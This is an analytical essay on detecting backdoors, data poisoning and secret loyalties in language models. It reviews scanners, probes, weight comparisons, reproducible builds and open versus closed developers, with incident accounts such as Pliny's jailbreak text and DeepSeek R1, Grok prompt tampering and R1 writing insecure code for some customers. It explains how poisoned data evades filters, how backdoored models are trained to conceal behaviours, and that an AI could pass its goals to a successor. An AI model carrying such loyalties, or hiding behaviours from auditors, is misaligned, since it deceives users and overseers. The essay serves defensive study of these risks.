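The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and gave no false alarms on the clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a phrase that worked as a trigger but looked nothing like the real one. It also beat two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on every group of models for which Bullwinkel and colleagues had results to compare. When the scanner missed a backdoor, either its second step had failed to isolate the trigger or its third had ranked the trigger too low.

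Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen, yet it would be useless for a site with hundreds of thousands of models. The models were also small. The largest Chinese open model of early 2026 is about 200 times the size of the largest one tested.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be used alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't run it. The fourth step also needs a suitable way to measure the hidden behaviour. Hallam's assistant, which recommends the right paprika in otherwise varied recipes, would probably pass both existing checks. The team suggests that others could design more checks.

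Triggers that depend on meaning are a problem for the first step too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to people expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used a single generation setting rather than Microsoft's 510, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail, but the texts it produced contain very little that the later steps could use.

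### When the tester knows what to fear

An auditor may fear a specific backdoor, such as a phrase that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights to test whether knowing the feared behaviour helps an auditor find the backdoor. In their tests, the auditor has the model's weights but neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

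Search methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. Trial and error did better. The team inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the feared behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A real auditor would have a harder job, because they couldn't be sure that their candidates included the trigger.

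Many of the other high-ranking tokens were *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model misbehave even without a backdoor. In one model, 97% of the random candidates produced the feared behaviour, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. This search uses only the model's answers, so a customer of a closed service could attempt it with about 3.6 million requests. A further measurement removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers, but it requires the weights.

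One type of backdoor in the collection had no trigger phrase. The model became negative about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack they built, because someone who doesn't already suspect the target can't find it by searching through tokens. Hallam's secret loyalty would be much the same, but with praise instead of criticism. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, using the model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

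### Probes of a model's internal activity

A *probe* is a simple test that someone applies to a model's internal activity while it processes an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-known example, by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2024. They found a direction u in the model's internal activity and scored each input x by

score(x) = h(x) · u

where h(x) is the list of internal values at the last token. They did not need examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour to find u. The score separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 50% would be guessing.

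More varied backdoors have proved harder to detect. *Sparse autoencoders* are additional networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), the best single feature had an AUROC of 78 to 87%, depending on the model, on types of backdoor it had not been chosen to detect. Older probes were less consistent. With an AUROC in that range, a company that set the detector to catch most triggers would also get many false alarms, because nearly all its traffic is harmless.

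*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect separation in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers knew the trigger, a fixed sequence that made the model switch from English to French or German. They also found that the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. A detector can therefore work well without showing how to disable the backdoor.

A probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand, because even a perfectly accurate probe can only react to a trigger that someone has typed. The bank could usefully run it on every request and stop the model at the first alarm, but a week of testing without an alarm wouldn't show that the model had no backdoor.

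### Comparing a model with its base

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look at what has changed between a suspect model and the base model it came from. No one has to type the trigger for this. For each layer they compute

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

and find the directions in which the weights changed most. They then estimate how each direction would affect the model's output and list the tokens it makes more likely. If further training had given a model a hidden habit of talking about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

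The best version put a revealing word among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, all built on one model with 4 billion weights. But the team knew which word to look for, and says the score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors. An auditor would have to recognise the word in lists from many layers. Tests on comparison models without backdoors also revealed some false leads. One method ranked the trigger phrase just as high when a model had only been trained on the phrase with normal responses. When the team built backdoors to evade detection, no single method worked against every evasion.

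The comparison works only if the auditor knows which base model the suspect model was trained from and has a copy of it. It also assumes that the base is clean, because a backdoor already in the base would largely cancel out in the subtraction.

### What a clean scan is worth

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on backdoor detection for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that statistical analysis of weights is fast but much less effective on large models, while searching for triggers is more effective but takes a lot of computation. The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, such as associating cows with grass, which makes it harder to tell sabotage from ordinary error. The report describes backdoor detection in large language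 models as an unsolved problem and recommends provenance checks alongside filtering and monitoring.

A tester who has the weights can still do much more than one who sees only the model's answers. The tester can run millions of trials without the developer's permission, examine the model's internal activity, and compare it with related models. A closed model's customers can do none of this, though the developer may let outside assessors do it for them. But all of these methods can detect only particular signs of a backdoor, so a clean result means only that those signs were absent.

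Suppose the bank thinks one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor. If all those backdoors were like the fixed replies in Microsoft's test, and the scanner really gave no false alarms, a clean scan would reduce the risk to about one in 800. If the scanner couldn't detect any of them, the risk would still be one in a hundred. The bank doesn't know which kind it faces, and an attacker can choose a kind that the published scanners miss.

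If an attacker poisons the training data using a trigger that no scanner recognises, a complete and accurate training record will still contain the poisoned examples, though they may be hard to spot. The record also provides information that several of these detectors lack, namely the correct base model to subtract and the triggered examples from which Kaneko's defender could reconstruct the trigger.

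## The argument for publishing training data and checkpoints

Because scanners can miss a backdoor, advocates of fully open models want outsiders to be able to examine what went into a model as well. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper about a small model built for auditing, describes the aim as letting people verify a developer's claims about training instead of trusting them. The argument has four premises:

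1. The published data are all the data that the developer used.
2. The checkpoints let other people confirm that these data produced these weights.
3. Anyone who inspects the data will find a planted behaviour.
4. Someone will do the work.

If all four are true, someone will eventually find a backdoor in a fully open model, but if any one is false, it may go unnoticed. Openness can still be useful without that certainty, because an employee who sees a one-in-three chance that a stranger will find the planted examples may well decide not to plant them.

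Nobody can tell whether published training data are complete just by reading them. Suppose Hallam & Sons publishes every recipe it used to train its model except 300 that praise its paprika. Nothing in the remaining recipes would reveal the omission. To detect it, an outsider would have to repeat at least some of the training and show that the published recipes don't produce the published weights.

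### Reproducible builds

Ordinary software has a similar problem. Programmers can read the source code, but users run a compiled file, which is almost as hard to read as a model's weights. Someone who downloads the file can't easily tell whether it contains only what is in the published source.

A *reproducible build* solves this. The developers remove whatever varies from one compilation to the next, such as the date, so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Several people then compile the code independently and compare their results with the file on the download page, since even a one-bit difference needs explaining.

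A case from 2024 shows why the comparison matters. A maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, released a version containing a backdoor. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it because logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should have. Comparing the package with the repository would have turned up the extra code. (Such packages often contain harmless extra files, so somebody would still have had to look closely.)

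*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) applies the idea to AI and calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". But training a model differs from compiling a program in several ways.

Repeating a training run doesn't normally give the same weights. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 is 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) is 0, because the computer rounds away the 1 when adding it to such a large number. A chip that sums thousands of numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they build up because each training step starts from the result of the last one.

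Developers can force the chips to use a fixed order, but this slows them down. *DASH* (2026) reports a slowdown of up to 37.9% in a widely used method of computing attention, and offers a schedule that recovers part of the lost speed. The OPEN-1B team wanted identical results on hardware ranging from Nvidia chips to ordinary laptops, which made the most important calculations several times slower.

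Reinforcement learning is harder to rerun exactly because the model learns from responses it writes during training, and the rerun must reproduce those too. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, an early method for making a model's output exactly repeatable reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and later engineering brought the reduction down to about 34%.

Cost is another difference. A volunteer can compile most programs on a home computer, but training even a mid-sized model takes millions of dollars' worth of computing. Even after someone confirms that a model matches its training data, the data is much harder to inspect than a program's source code because it contains trillions of tokens.

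A reproducible build shows only that the source and the compiler together produce the file. If someone has tampered with the compiler, everyone who uses it will get the same bad result. A model that generates training examples for other models can pose a similar risk. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to a successor through such examples. Outsiders can read the many model-written examples in Olmo 3's post-training data, but publishing them doesn't show how the models that wrote them were trained.

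### What fully open projects release

Several other fully open projects joined Olmo 3 in the autumn of 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a model trained entirely on AMD's chips, and *SwaFlow* (2026) presents a set of experimental language models for research. Marin, also fully open, and K2-V2, LLM360's model with 70 billion weights, are slightly older.

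| Project | Training data | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | The tokens used, and the larger pools they came from | All intermediate checkpoints |
| Apertus 1.5 (8 and 70 billion) | A list of public datasets with versions and licences | Major intermediate checkpoints |
| Instella-MoE (16 billion) | The data mixtures | Checkpoints from every major stage |
| OPEN-1B (about 1 billion) | The complete pretraining dataset | Every 100 steps |
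| SwaFlow | The order of the data, and code to regenerate the data behind any step | 386 full training states |

All five also publish their training code. They differ in whether an outsider could resume training from a checkpoint exactly as the developer did. In the formula for a training step, the next weights depend on the current weights, the batch of data and the state of the optimizer. A checkpoint with only the weights is enough to study the model at that point, but not to repeat the next step.

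A full checkpoint of the larger Apertus model takes up about 1.2 terabytes, but only 132 gigabytes without the optimizer state. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the optimizer state only at the boundaries between training phases. Outsiders can also restart without a saved state from the beginning of the run and from each of the four steps that taught the model to handle longer documents, because the team started the optimizer afresh at those points. SwaFlow's 386 states are complete, so anyone can resume from any of them. Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving everything at every step would create major storage bottlenecks.

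The data can also have gaps, even when the developer hides nothing. Many of the image collections used for Apertus are lists of web addresses rather than image files. The team downloaded the pictures, but an outsider who follows the same links later may find that some are dead and others lead to different pictures. It would then be hard to prove that a missing picture was harmless.

OPEN-1B's data and checkpoints are public, and anyone can rerun any pretraining step on ordinary hardware. However, the library of operations that makes the arithmetic repeatable is proprietary. To be independent of the developer, an auditor would have to check that library or write a replacement.

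### Has anyone repeated a run?

Olmo 3's main pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. That is about 977,000 chip-hours, or just under $2 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. A rerun without crashes would cost somewhat less, because the figure includes time lost to them.

The logged pretraining runs for Apertus 1.5 used about 2 million chip-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity. They started from the finished Apertus 1.0 models, which had taken about 5 gigawatt-hours, so a verifier would need roughly 6 gigawatt-hours to repeat all of the training. Only a government or a rival developer could afford to do this for a frontier model.

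A long run also rarely finishes without interruption. According to the logs, the pretraining of the larger Apertus model ran in 130 segments, because jobs failed or had to make way for other users of the supercomputer. The operators also upgraded the operating system and the chips' driver during the project. Each such change could also keep a verifier's results from matching the original ones.

No one appears to have repeated the full training of Olmo 3 32B or Apertus 70B. People have repeated smaller runs, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the most informative account. The researchers rebuilt the pretraining of a model with 150 million weights from DataDecide, a suite of small open models. The released checkpoints didn't include the training settings, so the researchers first had to reconstruct them. With the right random seed, the rebuilt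 model's starting weights matched the original's exactly.

Partway through training, the copy had diverged from the released model and was 1.15 away on the paper's measure of distance. To check whether a mistake in the reconstruction had caused this, the team trained a second copy with the same seed, code and settings. The two copies were 1.12 apart, about as far as the first copy was from the released model. Models with different random seeds were 1.41 apart.

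This is good evidence that the reconstruction was faithful, but poor evidence that the original training data contained nothing extra, because a few hundred added documents could easily go unnoticed in a gap of that size. The rerun also can't replace the original in safety tests, since identically trained models can break on different jailbreaks, as the paper's title states. Without exactly repeatable arithmetic, a full rerun shows that the published recipe gives a similar model, but a verifier can learn more for less money by rerunning short stretches of training between checkpoints.

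Researchers use open training records when they can learn something new. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a variant of a small OLMo 2 model, trained on data modified so that one run could serve many experiments. Other researchers resumed training a Pythia model from its halfway point to study poisoning. But a team that spends $2 million retraining Olmo 3 to confirm its developer's account will end up with a copy of a model that anyone can download for free. Such checks happen mostly as a by-product of other work. For example, researchers found the likely mistake in one Pythia model's documentation about two years after the model's release, while testing a method for something else.

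### Evidence that access to the data helps

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 that is often cited in favour of access. They trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the software that scored its responses. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong because it had learned that this would raise its score. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

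The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of these made the difference. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe the game and note that sparse autoencoders, which analyze a model's internal activity, could recover the hidden objective, so the weights alone might have been enough. With only four teams, luck could also have played a part.

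Results from a larger set of models make it less likely that weights alone are enough. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

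The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many different openings for the suspect model to continue, so it needed no access to the weights. The tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse overall, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

The investigator never saw the training data, so *AuditBench* doesn't measure how much the data would have helped. But Sheshadri and colleagues published the data along with the models, so someone could give two groups of investigators the models and only one group the data. That would be a much better test than the four-team game.

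Lamerton and Roger come closest to a direct comparison. Their models have a secret loyalty to a particular politician. In a narrow set of circumstances, they encourage users to take extreme action that would benefit the politician, and otherwise behave like normal assistants. The researchers first tried five standard ways of getting such a model to reveal its loyalty, such as asking it directly or writing the beginning of its answer for it.

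None of the 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know who the beneficiary was, even in tests where the auditor knew what triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result for any method on any model was 17%.

The team looked at the data instead. They mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had another AI model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

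| Share of poisoned conversations | Expected among 100 | Given the top rating | Poisoned among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Someone who read only the top-rated conversations would have found the poison in all three samples, in sharp contrast to the 3,150 failures. However, the percentages are based on very small counts, and the last one on a single conversation. A result of one in three would not be surprising if the true figure for that mixture were anywhere between about 6% and 79%. If the first sample contained the expected number of poisoned conversations, the monitor also failed to give more than half of them the top rating.

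This poison was also fairly easy to recognise, because encouraging political violence is alarming to any reader. A recipe that calls for Hallam's paprika contains nothing that would warrant a 5 from the same monitor. A person might notice the pattern after forty such recipes, but the monitor rated each conversation separately.

### Finding 250 documents

Even the weakest mixture in that experiment contained one poisoned conversation in 32, but pretraining data can contain far less poison and still produce a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, to find out how much poison an attacker needs. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

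The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, it failed at every size. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens, so a random sample of 100 documents from the training data would almost certainly contain none of them.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is also easy to teach, and a secret loyalty might take more examples. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to teach a model a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, but about 60,000 to teach a loyalty.

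An inspector who can't rely on sampling has to use software to screen everything. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good the filter would have to be:

1. They take 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 poisoned tokens, as the amount that must reach the model.
2. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, one token in 1,000 gets through. The attacker therefore has to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens.
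3. A model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, would see 100 trillion tokens.
4. The attacker's share of the data is 287 million divided by 100 trillion, or 0.00029%.

With a 99% filter, a tenth of that would be enough. They conclude that even extremely accurate filters would let through enough poisoned data to compromise a model.

The calculation extrapolates a long way. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion weights and saw 260 billion tokens. The imagined model is about 385 times larger on both counts, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough. (Souly and colleagues also give the average length of their poisoned documents as 1,680 tokens, which would raise the attacker's totals by almost half.) The attack is also harder than the percentage makes it look, because 287 million tokens is about 250,000 documents, or about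 1,000 times the original 250. If the prankster planted only 250, the filter would let through a quarter of a document on average.

In another respect, the calculation overstates the filter's usefulness, because it assumes no false alarms, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Suppose the filter also flags 0.1% of harmless text. In 100 trillion tokens, that is 100 billion harmless tokens, compared with 287 million poisoned ones, so about one flagged token in 350 would be poisoned. A developer could discard everything flagged, though this would make the model somewhat worse, but an outsider who wants to know whether the model has a backdoor would have to look through all the flagged text.

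But in one way that outsider has an easier task than the developer, who must remove nearly all the poison to get a clean model. The outsider needs to find only one poisoned document to expose a backdoor, and can then search for others like it. Even a filter that caught 1% of poisoned documents would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250, if its misses were independent of one another. If the attacker has found a kind of document that the filter can't detect, it will probably miss all 250. Some poisoned data look harmless even to someone who knows what the attack is meant to do.

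Screening is also expensive. If a monitoring model costs a dollar per million tokens, reading Olmo 3's training mix of about 6 trillion tokens would cost $6 million, more than twice the estimated cost of training the model. Post-training datasets are much smaller. The main collection of instruction examples for Apertus 1.5 has 3.7 million entries, which would cost about $3,700 to read at 1,000 tokens each. Post-training data may also need screening the most, since Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet it less thoroughly than web text, even though an insider could tamper with it.

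Even a team that has all the data and knows what it is looking for can fail to find the cause of a model's behaviour. The finished Apertus 1.5 models sometimes claim that another company made them, especially in less widely spoken languages. Xu and colleagues checked the post-training data carefully and found nothing that gave the model another company's identity. They suspect an indirect effect from text written by other models, either on the web or in the published reasoning examples they used. The behaviour is harmless and, as far as anyone knows, nobody planted it. But if a visible quirk is so hard to trace, an inspector can hardly be expected to predict a hidden one from the data alone.

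### The costs of publishing

Copyright is an obstacle, because a developer may be allowed to train on a text but not to redistribute it. One reply is to use only data that others already distribute. *SwaFlow*'s models, for instance, use the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, whose licence permits redistribution with attribution. (Such a licence covers the collection as a whole, not the copyright in each page.)

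The Apertus team uses only publicly available datasets and excludes those restricted to non-commercial use. If a website's owner forbids crawlers today, the team also removes copies of the site from crawls made in earlier years. How much data a developer loses this way depends on how it treats websites whose preferences it doesn't know. For one large collection of web pages with images, removing only the sites known to object would remove about 2% of the data, while keeping only sites whose preferences are on file would remove about 96%. Xu and colleagues chose to remove only the sites known to object.

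They also acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. The restrictions on data may be part of the reason, but these projects also have far less money and computing power than the companies they compete with, so the effect of the restrictions is hard to isolate.

Personal information raises a different problem, because nobody can recall a dataset once people have downloaded it. Software can remove some personal details before publication, as it does for Apertus, but it won't catch them all. A supporter of openness could point out that closed developers train on many of the same pages, and that people can at least search a published dataset for their own names, but this is little comfort to someone who finds their home address in it.

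Publication could also help attackers. At present, someone who poisons web pages can't be sure that a developer will collect them or that they will pass the developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". They recommend keeping filters secret so that attackers can't keep adjusting their documents until they pass. A fully open project publishes its sources and its cleaning code, which an attacker can use to test poisoned documents in advance.

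But keeping the data secret hasn't prevented such attacks. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. DeepSeek had published R1's weights but not its training data. An attacker could still guess that a developer would collect popular public code, but outsiders couldn't search the data for the planted text.

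Souly and colleagues, defending the publication of their own results, make the related point that the defender moves second. An attacker must choose the poisoned documents before training, and they stay in the dataset, so inspectors can return to it years later with better tools. This favours publishing training data, provided the developer preserves exactly what it used.

One compromise is to publish the data that passed the filters but not the filters themselves. That is enough to repeat the training, because the model never saw the rejected text. An attacker can still check whether a particular page made it into the dataset, but learning this after training is less useful than being able to run the filter themselves beforehand.

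These arguments probably won't persuade a company that regards its data mix as a trade secret. Such a company could let a few inspectors see the data privately, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors.

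## The argument that closed developers carry the same backdoor risk

Supporters of open models argue that a buyer worried about backdoors is no safer paying for a closed model from a well-known company than downloading a free one, and should not trust the closed model more by default. A backdoor can get into a model through scraped web pages, a data contractor, an employee, an intruder or an order from the owner, whether or not the developer later publishes the weights. Customers of a closed model also have less chance of finding a backdoor, because they can inspect neither the data nor the weights.

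Backdoors can get into open and closed models in much the same ways, but the risk isn't necessarily equal, because attackers may target one kind of developer more often than the other.

### How an attacker gets in

Scraped web pages are the easiest way to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoning pretraining data requires no access to the company, so even a terrorist group with little money or skill could try it. Closed developers collect text from much the same web as open ones, so the same poisoned pages could reach both.

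Outsiders could also influence training through users' ratings. If a company trains on conversations that users have rated, outsiders could use a group of accounts to get the model to praise Hallam's paprika and give every such response a thumbs up. This only works against a developer that runs a service and learns from it. Most closed developers run one, but a university group that only publishes weights receives no ratings.

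Other post-training data is harder for an attacker to reach because most of it comes from private sources. The attacker usually needs someone inside the company or one of its suppliers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of data from outside firms, and they say researchers still need to develop good ways for a supplier to show that nobody has tampered with its data.

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and employees moderately likely ones, though the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They don't expect many ordinary criminals, because ransomware or stealing the weights pays better than corrupting them. The risk of theft gives closed developers an extra reason to invest in security, since anyone can already download open weights. But protecting weights from being copied doesn't stop an engineer who has permission to edit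 the training data, and Banerjee and Aarne find that preventing tampering has received much less attention than preventing theft.

An intruder could also leave the training alone and replace the finished model file with a poisoned one. Publishing the weights helps against this, because anyone who downloads the model can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the developer published. Customers of a hosted service can't make this check because they never see the file.

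A less familiar risk is that an AI system could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably couldn't do this but might be able to in the near future. The danger would be greatest at companies where AI does much of the development work, whether or not they release the weights.

So publication makes little difference to most of these routes. Developers differ in how much attackers want to get in and how well their security keeps attackers out. A spy agency would rather corrupt a model that the Pentagon uses than one that three universities use, and a large company can afford better security than a small one. A buyer who knows something about these differences can reasonably trust one developer more than another, but can't infer much from the fact that a model is closed.

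### Orders from the owner

A closed developer's security controls may not stop its own leaders from planting a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because they can often override those controls, have plausible reasons for unusual access, and may influence the internal review that should catch them. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle the data and weights directly and attract less notice.

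Volkswagen, one of their precedents, sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. This is close to a backdoor in reverse, since the trigger produced good behaviour. Volkswagen did this even though it was a famous company with a great deal to lose, and it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the allegations.

A dishonest owner doesn't need to train a backdoor into a model it hosts. If Hallam hosts its cooking assistant, it can add an instruction to recommend Hallam's paprika and remove it before an inspection. If Hallam publishes the weights, it loses control of the assistant, so any preference for its paprika has to be in the weights before release, and strangers can then search for it for as long as they like. An owner who wants lasting influence therefore has more reason to plant a backdoor in an open-weight model than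 in a hosted one, but also more reason to fear that someone will find it.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that secret loyalties deserve their own research field. If a developer openly tells its model to favour somebody, customers can complain and journalists can write about it. They can't do that when the loyalty is secret, so finding one requires technical methods. As Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the paper, loyalties vary in how broad their conditions are, from a fixed trigger to a model that judges every situation for itself. They also vary in how much freedom the model has to act, from one set response to whatever seems most useful to its beneficiary. An assistant that says "buy Hallam" after a code word is at the simple end of both scales. One that looks for ways to help Hallam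 in every conversation is at the other end, and Hallam might not be able to predict what it would do.

The paper proposes five lines of research:

1. Build models with secret loyalties of many kinds, so that others can study them.
2. Find out how well existing defences work on these models.
3. Test which ways of planting a loyalty succeed, such as spreading the poison over several stages of training.
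4. Check whether a backdoor can survive the training that turns a model into a safety monitor for other models.
5. Look for ways to detect and remove a loyalty in a finished model.

A secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which Kwon and colleagues see as one advantage for the defender. A tester can list the likely beneficiaries and check whether the model treats any of them differently from comparable people or firms. For Hallam's assistant, that would mean asking the same questions about a dozen spice merchants. Customers of a closed model could do this too, since they need only the model's answers. But it may not be enough. Lamerton and Roger's auditors did better when told who the beneficiary was, but they still missed the loyalty most of the time.

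Banerjee and Aarne suggest another precaution that works without access to the weights, which is to buy from several developers and have the models check each other's work. Unless one attacker has compromised all the companies, these checks should reveal if one model starts favouring somebody. But the models would have to be independent, and two closed American products could both be built on Kimi, as Composer 2 was, without the buyer knowing.

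### What has gone wrong so far

The incident people most often cite as real-world poisoning involves DeepSeek's R1 and text by Pliny the Liberator. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a prompt that asked R1 to recall what Pliny had written about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. R1 dropped its safety restrictions, even though it had no internet connection. Pliny had a public code repository with jailbreaks for more than 25 models, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on it.

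That is plausible, but they inferred it from the model's behaviour and didn't have the training data. R1 might have been trained on other text about Pliny, or the prompt might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. They don't report repeating the prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, which would have been a useful check. People can easily mistake the cause. In a similar case with Alibaba's Qwen, some observers called it poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks told The Stack that the model had found Pliny's text with its search tool.

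CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a more systematic test. The security company gave R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks, with 121 variations in who the code was supposedly for, and ran each combination five times. When the prompt didn't say who the code was for, R1 wrote seriously insecure code 19% of the time. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, it did so 27.2% of the time. Each figure comes from only 250 responses, so one or two of the 121 variations could show a gap that large by chance. But CrowdStrike also found significant effects for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

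R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so it could rule out a filter outside the model. A customer testing a hosted service couldn't have ruled that out.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write bad code for Tibetans. The company suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with certain words, which affected the code it wrote. For a programmer in Tibet, the result is much like a weak backdoor, even if nobody planted it. A complete training record might show where the associations came from, but a search for sabotage would find none.

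The best-documented case of tampering at a closed developer involved the system prompt, the instructions a service puts before every conversation, rather than the weights. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its code review and promised further checks on what employees could modify. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

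This shows that someone inside a closed company could get past review and change a model's behaviour for its users overnight. The change wasn't a backdoor, because it had no trigger and everybody could see the result, but a more careful person would have chosen something less conspicuous.

Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed model, Grok 4, that systematically looked up the views of Elon Musk, its developer's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. The developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a model can act as if it were loyal to someone without anyone having trained it to, which will make deliberately trained loyalties harder to prove.

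No public report appears to document a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used model, open or closed. Pliny's text comes closest, but its link to R1's training is only an inference. Kwon and colleagues would presumably have cited a clear case if they had known of one, but they rely on Grok and on models that researchers altered as demonstrations. The lack of a known case is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if people had good ways to look for backdoors. It is especially weak evidence about closed models, since few outsiders have been able to examine their weights.

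### What a closed developer can offer

A closed developer can answer that it provides things a download doesn't, starting with security. Banerjee and Aarne recommend, for example, that a company require several people to approve any change to the data or the deployed model, keep logs that nobody can alter, and plant known bad examples to check that its filters still catch them. These measures would make a backdoor harder to insert. But a developer can do the same before publishing its weights, and a closed developer's customers usually have to take its word that it does. Many of these measures also slow engineers down, which gives companies a reason to skip them.

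Customers may have better legal protection with a closed developer. A bank that pays for a service has a contract and can sue the company, while a free model often has no warranty and sometimes comes from a company in another country. But the bank can sue only after it discovers the backdoor and works out who is responsible. Criminal law may also be a weak deterrent in some cases. Banerjee and Aarne write that American law on economic espionage clearly covers an insider who works for a foreign government, but that, as far as they know, no court has decided whether the main law on computer crime covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the company gave them.

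Monitoring is a more distinctive advantage. If "blue kitchen" appears in one request in a million, a developer handling a hundred million requests a day would have about a hundred examples daily, far more than a bank could expect to find by testing. The developer could notice the pattern or run probes on all its traffic. Monitoring doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor. It also requires customers' permission, which those with the most sensitive work often refuse. For instance, the version of Claude that the Pentagon used recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them.

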